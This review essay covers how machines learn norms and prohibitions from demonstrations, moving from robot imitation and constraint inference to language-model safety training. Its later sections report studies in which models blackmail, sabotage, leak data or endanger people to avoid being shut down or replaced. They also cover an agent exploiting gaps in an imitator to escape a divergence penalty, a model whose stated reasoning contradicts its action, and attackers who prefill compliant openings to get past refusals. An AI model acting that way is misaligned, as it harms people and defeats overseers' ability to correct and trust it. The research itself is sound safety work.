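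None of these models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the description of how the environment works. Potential shaping, for example, cancels out only if the designer has the right discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one, and they describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated. Any error about the environment can have the same effect. Published estimates of how strongly people discount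 the future vary widely, so designers are unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Consider a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two actions that differ in value by 0.01. They pick the better one 50.25% of the time. If their preference were reversed, they would pick that same action 49.75% of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of observed choices to tell the two cases apart. Skalse and Abate prove that under every continuous behavioural model, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. In this example, mistaking one preference for the other does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent, but much more if they care a lot and choose carelessly.

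These are worst cases. A wrong model can still recover most of the reward, as it did with the naive demonstrators on the grids. Restricting the candidate rewards may help here too, as long as the true reward is still among them.

### What a clone does with the same mistakes

Behaviour cloning copies what the demonstrator does, mistakes included, and needs no planner because it does not try to work out what they want. If people leave soap on the cup in 20% of recorded washes, a well-trained clone gives that action a probability of 0.2. A robot that chooses actions with these probabilities will leave soap on about a fifth of its cups. A robot that always takes the most probable action will rinse every cup, and so do better than the people it learned from. This works only for occasional mistakes. If people leave soap on 60% of cups, the same robot will leave soap on all of them.

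Designers can filter out bad recordings if someone can recognise them. A broken cup is easy to spot. Alice puts off her work during the nine days recorded, but she still finishes the paper. A filter that checks only the result would keep that recording, and an assistant cloned from it would learn to put things off.

Cloning can also turn sensible behaviour into a mistake. Lazzati and colleagues describe a demonstrator on a line who picks left or right at random at the start, then keeps going that way until they reach the end. A clone that sees only its current position learns from recordings that pass through that position in both directions. It therefore keeps choosing its direction afresh, wanders back and forth, and sometimes fails to reach the end in time. Zeng and colleagues consider it unavoidable that human demonstrators will rely on memory of what they did earlier.

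Attitudes to risk create a similar problem. Muni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, note that standard imitation methods assume a demonstrator who maximises the average reward and ignores the past, whereas people care about risk and act on experience. They show that these methods cannot capture some of the policies that are best for someone who cares about risk. According to *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), such a person's best choice may depend on how much reward they have already collected. If a courier takes the slow, dependable road when there is time to spare but gambles on the fast one when running late, a clone that observes only the junction will sometimes gamble when it has plenty of time.

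The same caution can cause errors in IRL. Suppose the hallway takes 2 steps on nine days out of ten and 50 steps on the tenth, when a delivery blocks it. The hallway averages 6.8 steps, but a cautious demonstrator might still choose the outdoor route, which always takes 10. A model based only on averages would attribute this choice to a dislike of the hallway, and the robot would keep avoiding it after the deliveries stopped.

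## Can examples of good conduct show what must never be done?

In a thousand recordings of people washing up, nobody pours boiling water into the sink while someone's hands are in it, and nobody washes the cups in order of size. Nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two omissions, but a person watching would take the first for a prohibition and the second for chance, because they know boiling water burns skin.

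### What cloning does to an action nobody takes

A cloned policy typically gives each available action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Training lowers the loss −log π(a | s) for the recorded action a. For any other action b, the derivative of this loss with respect to the score z_b is π(b | s). Each training step therefore lowers the score of an unrecorded action in proportion to its current probability, regardless of anything else about the action.

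Suppose a robot holding a cup above a tiled floor can rinse it, scrub it, put it down or drop it, and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. If every recording of this state shows rinsing, training might raise that probability to 0.97 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. Dropping the cup becomes unlikely only because the probabilities must add up to one, and scrubbing, which is harmless, becomes just as unlikely. In a real network, training on similar states will also shift these numbers, but those recordings don't label any action as harmful either.

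Even this indirect pressure is missing in situations that no recording contains. If people always pour when the kettle boils, and no recording shows a hand in the sink at that moment, the most natural generalisation is to pour even when a hand is there.

### What 10,000 clean decisions establish

A long record without violations does provide some evidence. Suppose each decision independently has probability p of violating a prohibition. Then the probability of n decisions without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p, which is about 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

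After 10,000 decisions without a violation, the violation rate could still be 0.03%, or three violations in the next 10,000 decisions. A robot that issues five commands a second makes 10,000 decisions in about 33 minutes. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million decisions without a violation, which is about a week of nonstop washing up. Even then, the robot could still commit a violation every 56 hours.

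The uncertainty is usually greater than this, because successive decisions are not independent. At 600 decisions per wash, 10,000 decisions amount to about 17 washes. If whole washes are the independent units, up to 16% of washes could contain a violation. Opportunities to violate the rule may also be rare. If someone's hands are in the sink during one decision in 1,000, the record contains only ten chances to pour water on them, and ten clean decisions are compatible with a violation rate as high as 26% when hands are present.

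All these figures apply to whoever made the decisions. A demonstrator's clean record puts an upper bound on the demonstrator's violation rate, but the clone's rate could be higher because it also makes copying errors in situations its own actions lead to.

### How large is a penalty that nobody incurs?

An inferred reward can at least represent what a cloned policy cannot, by giving a terrible outcome a large negative number. The difficulty is finding out how large. Suppose a path runs beside a cliff, and on each pass the demonstrator either keeps to the path, for a total reward of 0, or steps off, for a reward of −P. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they step off with probability 1 / (1 + exp(P)):

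| Penalty P | Chance of stepping off, per pass | Expected falls in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 67 |
| 8 | 0.034% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If nobody falls in 10,000 passes, a penalty of 5 is ruled out and 8 is doubtful, but 10, 100 and 1,000 all fit the recordings. By the rule of three, n passes without a fall show only that the penalty P is at least about log(n/3), which is 8.1 for 10,000 passes and 12.7 for a million. Showing that the penalty is at least 100 would take more than 10⁴³ passes. Any penalty big enough to keep the demonstrator on the path produces nearly the same recordings, so if an algorithm reports a particular number above the minimum, that number comes from the algorithm's assumptions.

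The size of P matters when the robot has to weigh a risk. Say a shortcut saves five steps, each worth one point, but carries a 1% chance of going over the edge. If P is 10, the expected loss is only 0.1 points, so the shortcut is worth taking. The robot should avoid it if P is 1,000, because the expected loss is then 10 points, which is more than the five points saved.

### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tried to infer the missing number from how carefully people behave. They point out that a young animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's reaction, without seeing the predator kill anything. People operating a robot might likewise slow down when someone is standing nearby.

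Their test uses a grid of four by six squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling ends the run with a very large negative reward, reaching the goal ends it with a moderate positive one, and every move carries a small penalty. Moves sometimes go in a random direction. In the version with carefulness, the player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and its penalty rises in proportion to c.

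They compared three cases:

- A maximum-entropy method, from the work by Kim and colleagues on identifying rewards, received 10,000 simulated runs without carefulness. In theory it recovers the true reward from unlimited data. It found both the cliff and the goal, but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.
- A method that looks for the reward with the widest margin received 100 simulated runs by an optimal player with 14 levels of care. It recovered the severity of the fall.
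- A variant that tolerates imperfect play received ten runs by a person, who could hold down a key for longer to move more carefully. The inferred rewards varied a good deal, but the penalty for the cliff came out as severe.

Carefulness helps because the demonstrator pays for it on every move, including all the moves on which nothing goes wrong. Take a single step beside the cliff, and suppose that a slip is equally likely to go in any of four directions, one of them over the edge. With a penalty P, the expected loss at level c is 2⁻ᶜ × P / 4. One more level halves that loss, so a sensible player keeps adding levels until the saving no longer covers the cost:

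| Penalty, in units of the cost of one level | Best level of care | Chance of falling on that step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.012% |
| 100,000 | 14 | 0.0015% |

A player who always chooses level 7 reveals that the penalty is between 512 and 1,024 units. In this idealised case, observing one careful step gives more information about the penalty's severity than observing any feasible number of ordinary passes.

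The evidence is thin, though. The grid has 24 squares, and the only human player was an author of the paper who knew the game well. The comparison with the maximum-entropy method doesn't isolate the effect of carefulness, because that method also used a different algorithm and moves that never went astray. Hanslope and Aitchison also capped the rewards in the second case at 1,000. A method that maximises the margin tends to push rewards towards such a limit, so the size of the recovered penalty may partly reflect the cap.

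Outside a game, there is no on-screen bar showing how careful a person is being, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of the person's movements instead. But people also slow down when they are tired or the task is fiddly, and someone who doesn't know a pan is hot won't handle it carefully.

Someone who is still learning may reveal more about danger than a skilled demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, who gets into some dangerous situations that an experienced driver would rarely meet. The method assumes that each change in the learner's policy is a small step towards more reward, and infers the reward that best explains the sequence of changes. If the driver moves away from the barrier faster each lap, that is evidence that being near the barrier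 lowers the reward. Collecting this evidence still requires someone to accept the danger of the early laps.

### Inferring a prohibition from a route not taken

*Constraint inference* looks for the prohibition itself instead of a penalty. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a simple observation. If the demonstrator took a costly route when a cheaper one was available, and they normally keep costs down, something on the cheaper route was probably off limits. Their algorithm works as follows:

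1. Take a demonstration that is safe and as cheap as the rules allow.
2. Generate cheaper ways of doing the same task that are physically possible and obey all the known rules.
3. Conclude that each of these breaks at least one unknown rule.
4. Find the sets of forbidden places that include no place the demonstrator visited and at least one place on every cheaper route.

The second step produces the negative examples that the recordings lack. Chou and colleagues show how much this adds on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each square is either forbidden or not, so there are 2²⁵ possibilities at the start:

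| Demonstrations | Possible forbidden regions left, using only the squares visited | Also using the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

An entire route that is more efficient than the demonstrated one is weak evidence, because the forbidden square could be anywhere along it. If a route has seven squares and its two ends are known to be safe, learning that it breaks a rule eliminates at most one possibility in 32. Chou and colleagues therefore also change a demonstration at only one point. If the altered route is more efficient, the new point must be forbidden, which can eliminate half the possibilities.

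The three regions left after four demonstrations differ in only two squares. No task on this grid has a better route that passes through just one of the two, so further demonstrations would not help. Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the robot can move at most a distance d in one step, this reasoning can identify with certainty only the forbidden places within d of the region's edge. A route that reaches the middle must first cross the edge, and the edge alone is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that route. This limit matters little for a robot that also has to cross the edge, but it would matter for one that could arrive from above.

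The method may not even find the whole edge. When the demonstrator is minimizing path length, the method learns nothing from a straight stretch of a demonstration, because no shorter path exists to compare it with.

### What the observer must already know

The reasoning depends on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to minimize. Someone who walks home through a park because they like the trees has passed up a shorter street, and an algorithm built to assume they want the shortest route will mark that street as forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most methods take the reward as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations. But inferring the reward is the problem that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to solve. Assuming a known reward is reasonable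 for a robot arm that should reach a target by a short path, but much less so for a household.

The observer also has to know how the environment works, since avoiding a more efficient route is not evidence of a rule if that route is physically impossible. And the demonstrator has to be nearly as efficient as the rules permit. If their routes may be up to 10% longer than necessary, the observer can conclude from a route of 22 steps only that possible routes shorter than 20 steps are forbidden. Chou and colleagues tested their method on people steering a simulated car round an obstacle. They treated any route with a cost below 90% of the person's as certainly forbidden, and gave routes between 90% and 100% a probability of being forbidden that fell as the cost rose. This test produced the largest error in their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels would be wrong.

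### Only temptation leaves a trace

Several prohibitions usually fit the same recordings, and Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to rank them. In the maximum-entropy model, which they use, forbidding a region removes the routes that cross it, so the remaining routes become more probable. If a share q of routes would cross the region in the absence of any rule, forbidding it makes N recordings that avoid it more probable by a factor of

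(1 / (1 − q))ᴺ.

The most likely prohibition is the one that removes the largest share of expected routes without removing any that somebody took. The formula also shows what this method will miss:

| Share of routes that would cross the region | Gain in probability, 100 recordings | Gain in probability, 10,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 38,000 | over 10⁴⁵⁰ |
| 1% | 2.7 | over 10⁴³ |
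| 0.03% | 1.03 | 20 |
| 0.0001% | 1.0001 | 1.01 |

If people would otherwise do something one time in ten, its absence from a hundred recordings is strong evidence of a rule against it, but the absence of something people would hardly ever do anyway is little evidence of a rule. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, the task was to cross a grid from the bottom left to the bottom right. The true rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the algorithm never found because nobody heading for the bottom right would make that move.

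This is a serious limitation for the prohibitions that matter most. Few people washing up have any reason to pour boiling water on somebody's hands, so the recordings would rarely show it even if no rule forbade it. A robot with a slightly different goal or way of planning may have a reason to do that. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) accept this limit in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. They count the false prohibitions their method infers but not the real ones it misses, because no algorithm could discover from the recordings that a square is forbidden if no reasonable path goes near it.

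An algorithm can also infer too many prohibitions. If it may forbid any combination of squares, it always fits the demonstrations best by banning every square that nobody was seen entering. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping when the next one hardly improves the fit. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, their method matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its prohibitions were false.

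They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and took the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the middle and marked enough of its squares to make the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were not part of the obstacle. Few designers who want to learn a prohibition will have recordings from before it applied.

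A single violation in the demonstrations prevents this method from learning a rule. If 99 people walk around an obstacle and one steps over it, the algorithm has to reject a rule against stepping over it, because that rule would make the hundredth recording impossible.

### From certain rules to learned boundaries

Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation and gave its name to a family of methods. Liu and colleagues describe the loop these methods share. The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the prohibitions found so far, compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, forbids something the policy did but the demonstrators did not, and repeats until the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

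Glazier and colleagues replace prohibitions with learned penalties, called *soft constraints*. They fit a reward to the demonstrations and subtract it from the task's known reward to get the penalty. Occasional violations in the demonstrations lower the estimated penalty without erasing it, and the method also works when actions sometimes fail at random. Penalties attached to features carry over to new surroundings. After learning on one grid that squares of a certain colour carry a penalty, the algorithm did better on a rearranged grid than one that started afresh.

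A softer rule also makes it easier for a policy to comply while doing something terrible. Liu and colleagues set out one standard form, in which the expected total cost must stay within a budget. If a scald adds 100 to the cost and the budget is 0.1 per wash, a policy can scald somebody once in 1,000 washes on average and still comply.

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) borrows an idea from classification problems where only one of two classes has labels. The algorithm counts every demonstrated state as permitted, then trains a policy to earn more reward than the demonstrator did. The states this policy visits are unlabeled, since some are harmless and others presumably break a rule. The algorithm treats those furthest from any demonstrated state as forbidden and trains a neural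 network to separate them from the permitted ones.

They tested this with ten demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without approaching some tall cylinders. The learned boundary covered 94% of the truly forbidden space, and the resulting policy broke the rule on 0.47% of its steps. But only 48% of the space that the network forbade was really forbidden. A second version, which steers an existing movement around the learned boundary, covered 99.9% of the forbidden space, but only 42% of what it forbade was really forbidden. It broke the rule on 0.15% of steps, which would still average almost one violation over 600 steps. These are good results for a method that did not know the obstacles' shape, size or position, but it gets them by giving up a lot of permitted space.

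The outcome depends on how far a state must be from the demonstrations before the algorithm treats it as possibly forbidden. Nearly all undemonstrated behavior becomes forbidden if that distance is zero, while real prohibitions disappear if it is too large. Peng and Billard say choosing the distance can be tricky, and that some such parameter is generally unavoidable because infinitely many boundaries fit the same data.

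None of these methods recovers how serious a hard prohibition is. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) note that a self-driving car should give far more weight to avoiding pedestrians than to avoiding tree branches. They ask a person to sort recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to state roughly how far apart the groups are. Without those distances, a ranking shows that one violation is worse than another but not by how much. The recordings have to include violations, so the method does not learn from good conduct alone.

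### Norms and rewards

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning is poorly suited to norms, apart from the difficulty of finding the right reward or constraint. They stress that judging conduct involves considering how events unfold over time and what would have happened in other circumstances, and that a simple model of behaviour captures neither.

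Some ordinary rules depend on what happened earlier, such as washing your hands between touching raw chicken and making a salad. When the cook starts cutting the lettuce, the kitchen may look exactly the same whether or not they have washed. A reward that depends only on the visible state and the action has to treat the two cases alike. Scobee and Sastry also consider ordinary reward functions ill suited to tasks that depend on history. A designer can add "has touched raw chicken since last washing" to the state, but only if they already know the rule that the demonstrations were supposed to teach.

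A record of good conduct may not show how someone would act in other circumstances. Two guests might both leave their host's letters unread, one out of respect for the host's privacy and the other because they never found the drawer. Their recorded behaviour is identical, but only the first can be trusted not to read the letters when left alone in the house.

A reward also puts everything on one scale. If a clean cup is worth 1 point and a scalded hand is worth −1,000, a plan that scalds one hand and washes 1,001 extra cups scores higher than a plan that does neither. A larger penalty only increases the number of cups needed to outweigh the scald. Chou and colleagues make a similar point about cars, which have to avoid collisions rather than just incur a penalty for them.

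One could reasonably reply that many norms may be broken when enough is at stake. Glazier and colleagues give the example of speeding in an emergency. When a rule limits the average amount of violation, Liu and colleagues show that some penalty leads to the same best policy as the rule. But the right penalty depends on the task. A penalty large enough to make a robot follow the rule when washing one cup may be too small when a hundred cups are waiting, whereas the rule stays the same. This is a reason to learn or state the rule separately from the reward, whether or not any prohibitions are absolute. Arnold and colleagues recommend a hybrid design along these lines, which does not rely on an inferred reward alone for ethical conduct.

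### Does a faithful imitator need the prohibitions?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are much more optimistic about imitation in *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their concern is human extinction, but their reasoning also applies to smaller harms such as scalding someone. A machine that does what a person would do does not need a list of prohibitions. If the person would never pour boiling water on someone, an accurate copy will not do it either, even if it does not know why. On this view, the missing labels matter less because the machine does not search for unusual ways to earn a reward. Most of the danger in the cliff and grid examples came from a planner that would exploit anything the inferred reward did not forbid.

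How much of the demonstrator's restraint the copy inherits depends on how accurate the copy is. An outcome the demonstrator would never cause can happen in any run where the two behave differently. According to the analysis of Foster and colleagues, they may differ in up to about 1% of runs with 1,000 demonstrations. By the same formula, guaranteeing fewer than one catastrophe in a million runs would take around ten million demonstrations.

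An imitator that knows when it is unsure can do better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and uses the probability left over to ask the demonstrator what to do. For example, three models might disagree about whether the person would pour the kettle now:

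| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ask | | | | 0.9 |

As long as a correct model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. It therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, even if nobody has labelled that action as wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, even in an environment that never resets. They also prove that the imitator's questions become rare over time.

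Asking the demonstrator what to do at the moment it matters is the strongest positive answer to the problem of missing prohibitions. It requires a person who is available and would behave well in the new situation, and the right model of that person must be among the machine's candidates. This second condition fails if the person acts on things the machine cannot observe. An ordinary network trained by imitation has no set of candidate models and chooses an action without asking.

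### Adding a reward to an imitator

Designers often want a machine that is more capable than the people it learned from, so they train an imitator and then improve it by reinforcement learning. To preserve the imitator's restraint, they penalise the new policy for departing from the imitator, and they usually measure the departure by the *KL divergence*. When the new policy is certain to take an action that the imitator would take with probability p, that step adds log(1/p) to the divergence.

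If designers could measure divergence from the demonstrator, limiting it would completely rule out acts the demonstrator would never commit, because those acts have a probability of 0 and so an infinite penalty. But designers can measure divergence only from the imitator, which may give such an act a probability of 0.001 because the demonstrations never showed anyone refusing. The penalty is then log 1,000, or about 6.9. A limit that allows an average divergence of 0.05 per step permits a total of 30 over 600 steps, enough for four of these acts.

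Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the problem remains even when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every hypothesis about the demonstrator that fits the data. In a situation without precedent, such a predictor cannot rule out much, so it gives simple behaviours a fair amount of probability even when the demonstrator would never choose them. A capable agent can exploit this by first doing something harmless but unusual. From then on, it is in situations the recordings don't cover, and it can pursue its reward while its measured divergence from the imitator stays small.

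They also trained a language model this way with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, but they judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The theorem therefore describes a risk that grows as the agent gets better at finding such openings.

The result does not contradict Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation, since the trouble starts when a designer adds a reward and the agent begins to look for gaps in what the imitator learned. As a replacement, Cohen and colleagues propose "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses a cautious imitator like the one in the table, so an action gets an infinite penalty if even one plausible model of the demonstrator rules it out. The proposal is theoretical and again relies on someone to answer when the models disagree.

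## Do language models learn values from examples of good answers?

A language model learns from its pre-training text that boiling water burns skin and that people mind being burned, before it is fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The robot at the sink had no such background, so it could not tell which patterns in its demonstrations reflected prohibitions and which were coincidences. Supervised fine-tuning is still behaviour cloning, but the examples may have less to teach a language model because they only need to indicate which of the many things it has read about should guide its answers.

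Unlike recordings of movements, written answers can also include the reasons behind them, and a model trained on such answers learns to write reasons too. In 2026, several groups tested whether training on reasons changes what a model does in situations that its examples do not cover.

### Refusals that depended on the first few words

Earlier chatbots gave reason to doubt that examples of good answers taught values at all. In 2024 Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. A refusal nearly always opens with a phrase such as "I cannot", and after that opening even a model without safety training tends to go on refusing, so learning the opening was enough to fit the examples. If an attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the safety-trained model often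 completed it.

This is the same distribution shift that occurs in robots trained by behavioral cloning. Good answers do not contain harmful openings, so the models had no example of what to do after one. Qi and colleagues added *recovery examples*, in which an answer starts to comply, then breaks off and refuses. Training on these made their models harder to attack. These findings come from chatbots of that period. Later studies cover models that act on their own, using tools such as email, and whose misconduct may not begin with a telltale phrase.

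### Ten thousand temptations declined

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in a fictional office to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train such behaviour out of its own models. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training, then tested it in invented scenarios where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The scenarios were published after the model's pre-training, so the pre-training data could not have included them. On average, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

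The obvious remedy was to show it the right behaviour. The researchers had Claude generate scenarios much like the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the temptation. Every transcript showed the desired action, yet misconduct only fell to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still declined, but more often discussed the ethics of its choice instead of ignoring the temptation. The results were much better:

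| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Temptations declined | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Temptations declined, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The comparison between the second and third rows does not perfectly isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions also changed how the assistant declined. In one transcript, it planned to object openly to an unfair performance measure and take the matter through proper channels. But the assistant declined in both sets, so an engineer who checked only for that would have rated them equally good.

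In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and reversible, but declines to choose a number. Training on such conversations worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text that resembled the test.

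The quality of the answers mattered far more than the quality of the questions. Claude drafted each answer in the advice set, then rewrote it with reference to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the questions raised misconduct only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Having a model write the answers also avoided paying experts to write them.

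Training on scenarios close to the test lowered misconduct on the test but did not improve results on broader automated audits, which covered situations unlike the training examples. The advice set did better on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training left out test-like scenarios. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The experiments are better evidence that a low misconduct score after training on near-copies of a test is a poor predictor of conduct elsewhere.

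Kutasov and colleagues blame the original misconduct mainly on gaps in what the training covered. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued as fictional AIs tend to. In one sabotage scenario, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training another experimental model on both fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although this material was not aimed at the test scenarios.

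If they are right about the dramatic story, the test partly measures how a model continues a thriller, which may differ from what it would do with a real company's email. Anthropic was also testing its own models and used Claude to write both the scenarios and the answers, so any blind spot in Claude could affect both. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in other scenarios, and that they studied mostly small and medium-sized Claude models.

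### The same cheeses and two sets of values

An example given without a reason can be consistent with several values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with transcripts in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant could be choosing affordable things, American things, or just those particular cheeses. More transcripts about the same cheeses would not show which explanation is correct.

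Their method, *model spec midtraining*, adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. A *model spec* is a document, like Anthropic's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. In the added stage, the model trains on a large and varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and explain its reasons. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the documents for each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

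The first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the cheese transcripts. Copies trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese transcripts showed the values more weakly. Mindermann and Armstrong had argued that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour without assumptions from elsewhere, and here the documents supplied such an assumption in ordinary language.

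In a later experiment closer to practical use, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained for instance how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two versions of the Qwen model on documents about the spec, and fine-tuned them only on conversations with one question and one answer. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent and learned from its messages that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

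Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, later ran the same test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. They obtained similar rates of misconduct:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original result | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original result | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
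| Documents first, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. With Qwen3, fine-tuning on written reasoning produced most of the effect, and in the repeated test the documents lowered the result by only another three points.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. On Qwen3, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning did as well as the documents when there were enough examples, and both approaches brought misconduct close to zero. Li and colleagues caution that the advantage of the documents might therefore disappear in the much longer reasoning training that developers now use, and it would take a harder test to find out.

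Li and colleagues also used the method to test whether to give a model rules or reasons. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one instead added more detailed rules of the same length. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5 models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases, compared with 12% after the detailed rules and 2% after the explanations. Explanations seem to help a model apply a rule as intended, though detailed rules are a reasonable second best.

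### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues also built a fictional world to test how well this approach copes with imperfect examples. In it, a model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, whose rules give priority, for example, to crews that have had less work that year. The researchers trained one copy of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who minimise cost. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

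When following the charter later meant passing over the cheapest crew, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a new setting. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the clerk acted against the motive from the documents, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

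A sensible learner should react strongly to those 164 examples, even though the result looks alarming. The other 8,028 give no evidence about which motive the clerk has, because both motives lead to the same choice. Suppose a charter-following clerk would choose a cheaper crew in breach of the charter once in 100 conflicts, while a cost-minimising clerk would do so 99 times. Each conflicting example then favours the cost-minimising explanation by a factor of 99, and three of them favour it by almost a million. The experiment does show how precise a designer has to be. If 2% of the answers in a large training set happen to reward the wrong motive, and nothing else in the set distinguishes the motives, those answers can decide what the model learns.

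Talking to the model did not easily reveal the change either. After training on the conflicting examples, the first copy could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making money. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The Claude experiments suggest that including reasons in the training text can help, but a model that writes good reasons does not necessarily act on them.

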